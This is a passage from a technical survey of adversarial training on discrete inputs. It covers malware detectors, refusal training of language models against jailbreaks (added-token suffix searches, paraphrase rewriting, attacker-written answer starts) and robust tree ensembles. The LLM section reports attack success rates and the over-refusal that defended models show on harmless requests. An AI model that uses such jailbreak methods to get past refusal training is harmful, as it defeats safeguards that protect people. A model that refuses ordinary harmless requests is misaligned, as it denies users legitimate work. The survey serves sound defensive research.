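x₁x₂ − 0.1(x₁ + x₂)

Setting either feature alone lowers the loss by 0.1, while setting both raises it by 0.8. Both derivatives at the starting point are −0.1, so an attacker following the ranking would make neither change. Testing each single change exactly leads to the same choice. The ranking also fails when the gradient or the probabilities are uninformative, as in the miscalibrated text classifiers described earlier.

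### Stepping and rounding

Another approach is to pretend that the inputs are continuous during the search:

1. Treat 0 and 1 as the ends of an interval and run PGD inside it.
2. Round each coordinate to a legal value, and undo any change that the attacker isn't allowed to make.
3. Run the real model on the rounded input, and keep it only if its loss is higher than the original's.

This can find combinations that the ranking misses. In the two-feature example, both derivatives are positive wherever both coordinates exceed 0.1, so at least 81% of random starting points in the square lead to (1, 1). A search that starts at (0, 0) still fails to reach (1, 1).

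After rounding, the result is again a legal input, so its loss can't exceed the discrete maximum, but the loss before rounding can. For example, a feature x might change the loss by 4x(1 − x), which is 0 at both legal values and 1 at x = 0.5. Ordinary training never includes an input of 0.5, so nothing prevents such a bump. PGD moves x to 0.5, and rounding x to 0 or 1 then removes the entire increase in loss.

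Rounding works less well for text. If the attack moves an embedding less than half the distance to the nearest other token, rounding to the nearest token returns the original token.

### Letting the attacker move between legal inputs

The option that needs the least compute is to skip the rounding and train on points that don't correspond to valid inputs. For a language model, the attacker adds a vector to the embedding of each token in the prompt, or to the values in a hidden layer, and PGD keeps the length of each vector within a chosen limit ε.

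If the continuous set contains every legal input, its exact maximum loss is at least as high as the maximum over legal inputs, so training against it is safe but may waste capacity. In the 4x(1 − x) example, the defender would use capacity to reduce a loss of 1 that no real attacker can cause. A small set can leave out legal inputs and underestimate the maximum. If each coordinate in the two-feature example can move by at most 0.3, the largest increase is 0.03, while the legal change to (1, 1) gives an increase of 0.8.

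For language models, the maximum loss over embedding perturbations usually does not bound the loss from text attacks. An attacker who adds 20 tokens to a prompt produces a longer sequence, which no perturbation of the original tokens can match, however large ε is. PGD may also stop below the continuous maximum. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether training on embedding perturbations protects against attacks that use real text.

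### Malware detectors

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, wrote the min-max problem directly over binary features. They represented each Windows program by 22,761 zeros and ones, one for each system function found in their collection. The attacker may only change zeros to ones, since adding a function call should leave the program working, while removing one might break it. A program that starts with 100 ones therefore has 2²²⁶⁶¹ allowed versions.

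Only the malicious programs go through the inner maximisation, because writers of harmless software have no reason to want it flagged. Al-Dujaili and colleagues compared four attacks, each with 50 steps:

- **Step and round** takes gradient-sign steps of 0.02, enough to carry a feature from 0 to 1, and rounds at a fixed threshold.
- **Step and random round** draws a new threshold for each feature, so a value of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3.
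- **Many flips** sets, at each step, every feature whose derivative is at least the length of the gradient divided by √22,761. It keeps the best input it visits.
- **Single flips** changes only the feature with the largest derivative at each step.

They trained a network with three hidden layers against each attack on 19,000 malicious and 19,000 harmless programs, split into training, validation and test sets. They also included an earlier attack and training method by Grosse and colleagues, which raises the network's "harmless" output directly. The table gives the percentage of malicious test programs that evaded detection.

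| Trained against | No attack | Step and round | Step and random round | Many flips | Single flips | Grosse attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Step and round | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Step and random round | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Many flips | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| Single flips | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
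| Grosse attack | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

Each network resists the attack it trained on, as the FGSM-trained image networks did, but most fail badly against some other attack. Random rounding gave the best defence by a clear margin. Al-Dujaili and colleagues describe the resulting network as robust to the Grosse attack too, but that description is too favourable, since the attack had an evasion rate of 35%. The network also wrongly flagged 11.8% of harmless programs, compared with 8.2% for the ordinary network, which amounts to about 137 more false alarms among the 3,800 harmless programs in the test set.

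They attribute the success of random rounding to variety. They estimate that training with it covered four times as many distinct malware vectors as ordinary training. But training with the many-flips attack covered 3.5 times as many and training with the Grosse attack only 1.6 times as many, and the networks trained with these two attacks have almost the same worst-case evasion rate, so variety can't be the whole explanation.

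The single-flips attack may be weak partly because of a flaw in its update rule. As the paper defines it, the rule can choose a feature that the program already has. The constraint then restores that feature, so the input stays the same and every later step makes the same choice. Grosse's similar method evaded the undefended network 99.7% of the time, so adding features one at a time doesn't in itself make an attack weak.

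#### Whether the changed program still works

The experiments change feature vectors, and the paper doesn't describe rebuilding any programs to match them. A vector counts as an adversarial example only if someone can write a program that has exactly those features, still runs and still does its damage. Adding one function to a program may bring in others from the same library, and a different detector could flag a program with thousands of added functions. The add-only set probably includes many vectors that no working program has, which makes the measured evasion rates too high.

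The set is also too small because the add-only rule excludes removing features, which a malware author can do by rewriting a program to do the same thing by other means. A low evasion rate in the table therefore isn't an upper bound on a real attacker's success. To measure that success, a tester would have to rebuild each changed program, run it in isolation and check that it behaves the same.

### Training language models to refuse

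Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker tries to rewrite or extend a request so that the model answers it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets an answer that a judge (usually another model) labels harmful.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines the training loss that most later work uses. Each training example has a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The attack modifies the request to make the harmful answer as likely as possible. The loss has three parts: an "away" term that makes the harmful answer less likely, a "toward" term that makes the refusal more likely, and an ordinary training term on harmless conversations. Without the last term, the model can learn to refuse everything.

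This differs slightly from the min-max problem because the attacker maximises only the away term, and a different change might do more to make the refusal unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues leave attacking the toward term separately for future work. Their away term is the logarithm of the harmful answer's probability, which can fall without limit, so they have to reduce its influence sharply below a cut-off.

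#### Training on discrete attacks

The method in *HarmBench* is called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). Its attack searches for a string of tokens to add to the request, using the gradient to rank substitutions. A full search took 20 minutes per request on one graphics card, far too long for a training loop, so Mazeika and colleagues keep the partly finished attacks from one batch to the next:

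1. Keep a pool of 180 attacked requests.
2. Draw eight of them and improve each with five search steps against the current model.
3. Update the model on the results.
4. Every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

Training a model with seven billion parameters took 16 hours on eight GPUs. Attacks of the kind used in training succeeded 5.9% of the time against this model and 31.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat. The gains were smaller against attacks that work differently, such as using a second language model to rewrite the request. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need several different kinds of attack.

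R2D2 also made the model refuse too much. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, as the harmful requests in its training data were. The model had partly learned to refuse requests based on their phrasing. For example, it refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please".

#### Training on embedding perturbations

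Xhonneux and colleagues instead run ten PGD steps on the embeddings of the request. Their method, CAT (continuous adversarial training), uses the three-part loss. A variant called CAPO works without harmless conversations. It compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model, which discourages the model from starting to refuse every request.

They count 165.6 million passes through the network for R2D2, 234,000 for CAT and 552,960 for CAPO, so R2D2 needs about 700 times as many as CAT. The R2D2 count assumes 2,000 updates with 32 attacked requests each, taken from the public code. *HarmBench* instead describes 500 updates with eight requests each, which would reduce the ratio to about 44. The difference in GPU time is smaller still, with *MixAT* (Dékány et al., 2025) listing 128 GPU-hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT. Discrete attacks still take a lot of computation, and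 *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives the same reason for working with embeddings.

The table shows Xhonneux and colleagues' results against two discrete attacks, the search for added tokens and rewriting by a second model.

| Model and training | Added tokens succeed | Rewriting succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
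| Gemma 2B, original | 70% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |

So robustness to embedding perturbations carries over to discrete attacks, at least in part. The gain comes from the attack during training, because the same fine-tuning without it left the success rate of added tokens within 2.5 points of the original. Masked gradients don't seem to be the cause, since an embedding attack of unlimited size still broke every model.

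Robustness to embedding attacks carries over unevenly to text attacks, though. On Mistral-7B, CAT stopped most attacks that added tokens but few of those that rewrote the request. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under the token search, but their p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would produce. All the models in that comparison were versions of Gemma trained with CAPO.

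#### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training moves the attack to the network's hidden layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturb four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate limit on the size of each perturbation. They argue that hidden layers represent more abstract features, so an attack there might trigger the harmful capability itself, not just one way of asking for it.

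On Llama 3 8B, they compared ordinary refusal training with refusal training plus attacks on both the embeddings and the hidden layers.

| | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and hidden-layer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting succeeds | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Added tokens succeed | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
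| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement against attacks that add tokens, but it made attacks that rewrite the prompt more successful. The comparison doesn't include training with embedding attacks alone, so we can't tell how much the attacks on hidden layers contributed on this model. On Llama 2, the combined method used about 36 times fewer GPU-hours than R2D2 and matched or beat it on all but one measure. Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that got past the defence.

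### Mixing discrete and continuous attacks

For half the training batches, MixAT replaces the harmful request with a persuasive paraphrase, which takes little compute to generate, and then runs PGD within an embedding ball around the paraphrase. The discrete step moves the attack to valid text far from the original request, and the continuous step searches the embeddings around that text.

Dékány and colleagues count a request as broken if any of their attacks succeeds. They test over-refusal on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that look suspicious. The table gives their results for Zephyr-7B and their estimates of the training cost.

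| Training | Cost | Added tokens succeed | Any attack succeeds | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | $192 | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | $20 | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrases only | $9 | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | $11 | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT, with some added-token attacks | $80 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 trained on real text and CAT on inputs that don't correspond to real text, but with either method, at least one attack still succeeded on more than two-thirds of requests. The gaps in the kinds of attack each method covered seem to matter more than whether its training inputs were real text. Training on paraphrases and embedding perturbations in separate batches covers both kinds, but the resulting model was still vulnerable on 22.5% of requests and answered only 47.2% of XSTest prompts. Combining paraphrases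 and perturbations in a single attack during training improved both results.

MixAT causes more over-refusal on larger or newer models. It reduced the any-attack rate to 25% on Llama 3 8B, 15% on Qwen2.5-14B and 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B, but these models answered only 40%, 40.4% and 47.2% of the XSTest requests, which are harmless but look suspicious. A model that refuses this often will also refuse many harmful requests, so part of the measured robustness may come from a general tendency to refuse.

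The figures are also imprecise. Each attack result is based on 40 requests, so a 15% success rate means six successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29%. *MixAT* reports 12.5% in its text but 15.0% in its table for the same result. Dékány and colleagues measured a 7.5% success rate against the published R2D2 model when a second model rewrote the requests. For the same model and attack, Xhonneux and colleagues report 60% in their table and 40% in their text.

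In one comparison, adversarial training worked much better when the attack was renewed as the model changed. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated all the adversarial examples in advance on the original model, the any-attack rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3.

### Why embedding perturbations might help against text

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) offer the first theoretical explanation of continuous adversarial training. They study a linear transformer, a simplified language model that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. They prove an upper bound on the model's loss when an attacker alters the last few examples. This bound falls as the embedding radius ε used in training grows.

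This is weaker support than it sounds, because a falling upper bound doesn't mean that the loss falls, and the bound includes a constant term that ε doesn't reduce. More importantly, the attacker in the theorem makes small changes to real numbers. The inputs are continuous both before and after the embedding, so the theorem doesn't account for the gap between legal tokens.

Their experiments on six models show carry-over. CAT reduced the success rate of attacks that add tokens from 84.6% to 12.6% on Vicuna-7B and from 71.2% to 20.6% on Qwen2.5-7B, after about 15 minutes of training each. Quality sometimes fell severely. A judge model preferred Mistral-7B's answers to those of a reference model 91% of the time before training and 16% afterwards.

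The theory suggests that an embedding matrix should stretch all directions by similar amounts, so Fu and Wang add a penalty for uneven stretching. With the penalty, Vicuna's preference rate was 65% instead of 37%, while attacks using added tokens succeeded 16.4% of the time instead of 12.6%. But Fu and Wang also reduced the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which alone could explain the better answers. Changing the strength of the penalty had no clear effect.

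### Weighting the hardest requests

The methods above average the loss over all attacked requests, so good results on many requests can hide bad results on a few. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, add a second maximisation, over how much each request counts. Their method, WARDEN, in effect weights each request in proportion to e^(loss/T), and training adjusts T. For two requests with losses of 1 and 3, T = 2 gives weights of 27% and 73%, and T = 20 gives nearly equal weights.

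WARDEN leaves the embedding attack unchanged, so it can't find a discrete attack that the embedding search misses. It still helped where the original method left many weaknesses. On Mistral-7B, it lowered the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44.1% to 20.6% with CAPO and from 10.0% to 5.6% with CAT. On Llama 3 8B, one version reduced attack success to zero, but the model answered only 65% of simple harmless requests. Another version, which recomputes T at every step, reduced it from 6.25% to 4.5% and kept the model about as useful as CAT did.

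## Decision trees: exact worst cases and training against them

A language model has discrete inputs but differentiable layers, so an attacker can use gradients to rank possible substitutions. A decision tree has no useful input gradient, but it has finitely many possible outputs, and for a small enough model the attacker can find the worst one exactly.

### Trees and sums of trees

A decision tree is a branching series of tests, each of which compares one feature of the input with a threshold. For example, inputs with x₃ below 0.4 might go left and all others right. The input follows the branches to a leaf, which holds the number the tree outputs. A stump is the smallest useful tree, with one test and two leaves.

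Practitioners usually add up the outputs of many trees. In a random forest, the learning algorithm grows each tree separately on a random sample of the data. In boosting, it grows them one after another, and each new tree corrects errors of the sum so far. With two labels, +1 and −1, the sum F(x) is a score whose sign gives the prediction. The margin on an example x with label y is yF(x), as for the linear classifier. Such models are common in fraud detection, malware detection and other work with tabular data.

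*Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei, 2019) describes the output of a tree ensemble as "either flat or discontinuous everywhere" and concludes that adversarial training "assumes the use of differentiable learning models". *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) similarly says of defences for neural networks that "all of the current defense methods assume the model to be differentiable". The usual algorithms do assume a differentiable model, but the min-max objective itself does not require one.

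### Searching over cells

The thresholds of all the trees divide each feature's range into intervals. A cell consists of one interval for each feature. Inputs in the same cell pass and fail the same tests, so they reach the same leaves and have the same score. The attacker therefore needs to try only one input from each cell that overlaps the perturbation set, which reduces a maximum over infinitely many inputs to a maximum over a finite list.

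Suppose a model with one feature x is the sum of two stumps. Tree A gives −2 below 0.4 and +1 above it. Tree B gives +1 below 0.6 and −0.5 above it. The example is x = 0.5 with the label +1, and the budget is 0.15, so the attacker can choose any input from 0.35 to 0.65.

| Inputs | Tree A | Tree B | Score | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.4 | −2 | +1 | −1 | 1.313 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0.127 |
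| 0.6 to 0.65 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

The worst score is −1, so the model has an adversarial example at 0.39, and its robust loss is 1.313. The gradient at 0.5 is zero, and a random start would land below 0.4 only one time in six.

A quicker calculation takes the minimum of each tree separately. Tree A can fall to −2 and tree B to −0.5, so the score can't be below −2.5. This bound is valid but loose, because tree A reaches its minimum only below 0.4 and tree B only above 0.6. Interval bounds for networks are loose for the same reason.

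Listing the cells works here because there are only three. If the perturbation set covers three intervals on each of 20 features, there are about 3.5 billion cells.

### Why a sum of trees is hard to search

A single tree is easy to attack however many features it uses. Each leaf corresponds to a box of inputs, so the attacker checks which boxes overlap the perturbation set and picks the worst of those leaves. This takes time proportional to the number of leaves.

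Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) prove in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that deciding whether a sum of trees gives any input a positive score is NP-complete. They prove this by translating 3-SAT problems into trees. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. No known algorithm does this efficiently in every case.

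The translation uses one tree per clause, and a feature above 0.5 stands for "true". Each tree outputs 1 if the input satisfies its clause and −N otherwise, where N is the number of clauses. With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies all of them scores 13, and one that fails a single clause scores 12 − 13 = −1. Some input therefore gets a positive score exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a fast method that worked for every sum of trees would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

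The proof lets the attacker choose any input, but restricting the attacker to small changes doesn't make the problem easier, because if every feature starts at exactly 0.5, arbitrarily small changes can decide the result of every test. The problem is hard even for shallow trees with at most three tests on any path. However, the proof is about the worst ensembles that someone could construct, and Kantchelian and colleagues point out that those produced by ordinary training may be much easier to attack.

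### The integer program

Their exact attack searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction. It expresses the model as a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for such problems.

For the two stumps, let p = 1 if x is below 0.4 and q = 1 if x is below 0.6, with both 0 otherwise. Any x below 0.4 is also below 0.6, so the program needs the constraint p ≤ q. Each leaf has a variable that is 1 if the input reaches it. Tree A's two leaves have the variables p and 1 − p, and tree B's have q and 1 − q. The program is then

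minimise 0.1p + 0.1(1 − q)

subject to −2p + (1 − p) + q − 0.5(1 − q) ≤ 0

The problem is to minimise the distance from 0.5 to the chosen cell, subject to the prediction being wrong. Only p = q = 1 satisfies this constraint, at a distance of 0.1, so no budget below 0.1 is enough to cause a wrong prediction. To get the robust loss for a fixed budget instead, one can minimise the score subject to a limit on the distance.

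Deeper trees need constraints that tie each leaf variable to the tests on its path, but the size of the program still grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The program can also rule out impossible inputs. For example, if exactly one of several yes-or-no features must be 1, a single extra equation enforces this. A gradient step followed by rounding doesn't enforce it automatically.

The solver's running time is the main difficulty. Chen (2021), in *Robust Machine Learning Models and Their Applications*, speeds up the calculation by treating leaves as points in a graph, with an edge between two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. In the example, tree A's −2 leaf has an edge to tree B's +1 leaf but not to its −0.5 leaf, which rules out the impossible score of −2.5. Because the boxes have sides parallel to the axes, if every two boxes in a set overlap, some input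 lies in all of them. Each possible score is therefore the sum of the leaf values in a clique, a set in which every pair has an edge, with one leaf from each tree.

Finding the worst clique is still hard, so the method first combines small groups of trees, then groups of those groups. It can stop at any time with a valid bound, which gets tighter the longer it runs. Chen reports that the method is up to hundreds of times faster than the integer program.

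### How fragile ordinary tree ensembles are

Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, then measured the smallest change that fooled each one on 100 test images. The boosted trees misclassified only 0.25% of unchanged test images and the random forest 0.20%, yet they were the least robust models whether the size of the change was measured by ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ or ℓ0 (the number of changed pixels).

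The comparison is slightly unfair to trees. For the neural network and one other model, the distances came from heuristic attacks, which can only overestimate the smallest change. But the trees also did worse than two linear classifiers, whose distances were exact, so the result doesn't depend on the heuristic distances.

Part of the problem is that a sum of trees can rise and fall many times over a short range. In the two-stump example, the score goes from −1 to 2 and back to 0.5 as x increases. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call such an oscillation a glitch. They measure it by dividing the smaller of the two jumps by the distance over which both occur, which gives 1.5/0.2 = 7.5 here. In a boosted model for diagnosing breast cancer, they found a tiny range of one cell measurement over which the predicted likelihood of cancer dropped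 sharply and then jumped back up. Three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense.

They also checked whether the training data supported changes in the predicted label. An existing tool searched near 2,200 test examples for a published boosted model and found 258 cases where a small change flipped the prediction. In 35 of them, the nearby training data contained both labels, so the flip was reasonable. In 137, all the nearby training examples had the same label, and in the other 86 there was too little nearby data to tell. So among the 172 flips with enough nearby data to judge, about four in five had no support in the data.

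Chandra and colleagues prove that detecting glitches is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. Their integer program could still handle most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 within about an hour and a half. That is fast enough to inspect a finished model, but far too slow for adversarial training, which has to repeat the attack for every example.

### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues therefore train against a faster, approximate attack. It changes one feature at a time, always choosing the change that moves the score furthest in the wrong direction. It finds that change by going through each tree once and recording which leaves the input could reach if a single feature changed. This avoids rerunning the whole ensemble for every candidate value. Because the search is greedy, it can miss changes that only work together, as can the single-word substitutions for text.

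Their training method, adversarial boosting, repeats the following steps in every round:

1. Attack all 11,876 training images against the current model, changing at most 28 of the 784 pixels in each.
2. Add the attacked images, with their correct labels, to the original training set.
3. Fit the next tree to the combined set.
4. Discard the attacked images and start the next round.

After 1,000 rounds, the model had been trained on more than 11 million attacked images. It needed trees of depth 6 instead of 4 for acceptable accuracy, consistent with the finding that neural networks need extra capacity for adversarial training. Its test error was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary model, a difference of only one image out of 1,990.

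The hardened model resisted ℓ0 changes better than any other in the comparison, but it was clearly weaker than the ordinary boosted model against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes. The solver had not finished on the hardened model after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues used the smallest change it found in an hour. The true smallest change could be smaller but not larger, so the ℓ0 gain might be partly an effect of the weaker search, but the losses in the other three norms are real.

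Chen and colleagues suggest that the method fails because it attacks only the current sum of trees. The early trees are not trained on the adversarial examples from later rounds, yet they stay in the final model. In a neural network, every update can change all the weights, so this problem does not arise.

This can't be the main reason, though. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, ran the same kind of boosting with an ℓ∞ attack based on random search, much as *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* later augmented the training data of tree ensembles. The early trees were just as outdated there, yet on the same two digits, with a budget of 0.3, the exact robust error fell from 89.6% to 15.1%. A mismatch of norms seems a better explanation. Training against an attacker who can change 28 pixels by any amount encourages the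 model to spread its decisions over many pixels, but not to keep its thresholds away from common pixel values. An ℓ∞ attacker can then push many pixels across nearby thresholds at once.

### Choosing splits for the worst case

Chen and colleagues account for the attacker as they grow each tree. Ordinary training tries every threshold on every feature at a node, scores each split by how well it separates the labels or lowers the loss, and keeps the best. It ignores how far the examples are from the threshold. In their ten-point example, one split classifies 80% of the points correctly, but all ten are close enough to the threshold for the attacker to move them across, so the worst-case accuracy is zero. A split on the other feature classifies 70% correctly with or without an attack.

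The robust score of a split is the lowest score that the attacker can force by moving examples across the threshold. Only examples within ε of the threshold on the tested feature can cross, and the attacker can put each of them on either side. With 30 such examples there are about a billion arrangements, and training would have to search them for every candidate split. For boosted trees, the method therefore computes the score in only four cases and keeps the lowest.

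This example uses the score from XGBoost, a popular boosting program, for a first tree with logistic loss and no penalty terms. Four negative examples lie to the left of a threshold and four positive ones to the right. The three nearest the threshold on each side can cross it.

| Attacker's move | Left side | Right side | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 negative | 4 positive | 4.00 |
| All six go right | 1 negative | 3 negative, 4 positive | 0.57 |
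| All six go left | 4 negative, 3 positive | 1 positive | 0.57 |
| All six change sides | 1 negative, 3 positive | 3 negative, 1 positive | 1.00 |
| Not among the four cases: one positive goes left, three negatives go right | 1 negative, 1 positive | 3 negative, 3 positive | 0 |

The four-case method gives this split a robust score of 0.57, but the attacker can make the split worthless by choosing the last arrangement, which leaves both sides evenly mixed. The method checks only some of the attacker's options, so it can overrate a split but never underrate it. PGD can likewise underestimate a network's loss.

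The method still improved robustness on every data set that Chen and colleagues tested. The table shows the models that were small enough for the exact attack. The distance is the average size of the smallest ℓ∞ change that fools the model, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

| Data set | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust splits | Distance, ordinary | Distance, robust splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
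| Breast cancer | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Diabetes | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| cod-rna (genetic data) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| ijcnn1 (engine data) | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |

The benefit depends on the data. On the digits, the distance grew almost fivefold with almost no loss of accuracy, while on cod-rna it grew by 0.02 and accuracy fell by 8.5 points. Larger models required a gradient-free attack, which can be far from exact. On the ordinary digit model, this attack found an average distance of 0.168, more than two and a half times the true value.

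#### Costs instead of a uniform budget

A uniform budget makes little sense for many security features. A spammer can register a new domain name more cheaply than rent a new server, and, as with the malware detectors above, some features are easier to add than to remove. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives each feature its own limits, from x − l to x + h, and allows a larger change in the direction that is easier for the attacker. The limits can also depend on the example, so that harmless examples, for instance, can't change at all.

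Chen, Wang and colleagues replace the four cases with a greedy search, which takes the movable examples one at a time and puts each on the side that makes the split worse. In the example above, going from left to right, this finds the arrangement with a score of zero. The search has no guarantee in general, but they report that it gave a better solution than the four-case method 93% of the time. With an ordinary ℓ∞ budget, the average distance needed to fool their boosted trees was 1.25 times that for trees trained with the four-case method, and 1.7 times for random forests.

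On a data set of spam links from Twitter, their best model out of 19 raised the cost of evasion to 10.6 times that of the ordinary model. The cost measure was based on the same judgements about features as the training limits. Larger limits generally reduced accuracy and didn't always raise the cost of evasion.

Chen, Wang and colleagues claim that their separate limits on each feature can express everything that a set of attack rules can when each rule uses a set amount of a shared budget. This is true for a single split, where the attacker might use the whole budget on one feature, but not for a whole tree, because separate limits let the attacker use the same budget again on every feature.

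#### GROOT, TREANT and optimal trees

Two later methods, GROOT and TREANT, also change how a tree chooses its splits. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) reports that GROOT finds the best robust split at each node exactly and needs only constant extra time per candidate. TREANT minimises a loss under attack at each split, using an iterative procedure that takes much longer.

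Choosing the best split at each node doesn't guarantee the best tree, because an early split that looks slightly worse may allow better ones below it. Finding an optimal robust tree would mean choosing all the tests and leaf values together. Andriushchenko and Hein note that fitting a single tree exactly is NP-complete even without an attacker, although integer-programming solvers can handle moderately sized problems.

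### Training on all the cells at once

Calzavara and colleagues keep the usual boosting procedure and change the loss. In each round, boosting computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's score on every training example, and fits the next tree to these derivatives. The derivatives exist for any smooth loss, even if the score jumps as the input changes, because boosting doesn't differentiate with respect to the input.

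With an attacker, the loss on an example is the maximum over all the cells within reach. Calzavara and colleagues can list these cells before training begins, because every threshold that training might choose comes from a feature value in the training data. The maximum has kinks where cells tie, so they replace it with a smooth function called log-sum-exp:

ln( e^(loss in cell 1) + e^(loss in cell 2) + … )

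This is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of cells. For the two stumps it gives 1.87, compared with the true maximum of 1.31.

The derivative matters more than the value, because it determines what the next tree learns. With the exact maximum, only the worst cell would affect the derivative. Log-sum-exp weights each cell in proportion to e^loss, so in the example the worst cell gets 58% of the weight and the two harmless ones get the rest. With many cells, the worst one can get very little weight. Alongside 1,000 cells with a loss of 0.127, it would get about 0.3%. Multiplying all the losses by 10 inside the formula and dividing the result by 10 would fix this in the small example, where it gives 1.313, but their formula has no such factor.

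#### The Census Income experiment

They tested the method on a data set of about 48,000 people, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The imagined attacker earns less and wants to qualify for a loan. The attacker may, for example, claim up to eight extra working hours a week, up to $2,500 in extra capital gains, or a lower level of education. Each lie uses part of the attacker's budget. The largest budget allows all the permitted lies to be combined, which gives at most 432 versions of an application. That is few enough to test every one, so the results under attack are exact for this attacker.

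The table gives precision, the share of people predicted to be high earners who really are, and recall, the share of high earners the model finds. F1 combines the two into one number. Recall doesn't change under attack because high earners have no reason to lie.

| Training | Precision, no attack | Precision, attack | Recall | F1, no attack | F1, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 0.763 | 0.625 | 0.635 | 0.693 | 0.630 |
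| Adversarial boosting | 0.842 | 0.822 | 0.505 | 0.631 | 0.626 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.764 | 0.653 | 0.663 | 0.710 | 0.658 |

Log-sum-exp has the best F1 both with and without an attack. It leads ordinary boosting by 0.028 under attack, but most of that lead, 0.017, exists without an attack. The attack lowers log-sum-exp's precision by 11 points, compared with 14 for ordinary boosting and 2 for adversarial boosting. Dilution of the worst cell might explain this weak protection.

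Calzavara and colleagues criticise adversarial boosting for reducing recall. Only low earners lie, so the method adds only low earners to the training data, and the model predicts "low" too often. But F1 isn't necessarily the right measure for a lender. Under attack, 35% of the applicants that the log-sum-exp model accepts are low earners, compared with 18% for adversarial boosting. A lender who loses much more on a bad loan than on a missed customer would prefer the lower rate.

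### Exact training for stumps and certified trees

The hardness result does not apply if every tree is a stump. Each stump tests one feature, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature independently, so the worst case splits into a separate problem for each feature. Andriushchenko and Hein group the stumps by feature, sort their thresholds, and check each interval within the budget. In the two-stump example, this grouping gives −1 instead of −2.5. The calculation takes time proportional to T log T for T stumps, so even an ensemble with thousands of features is easy to verify.

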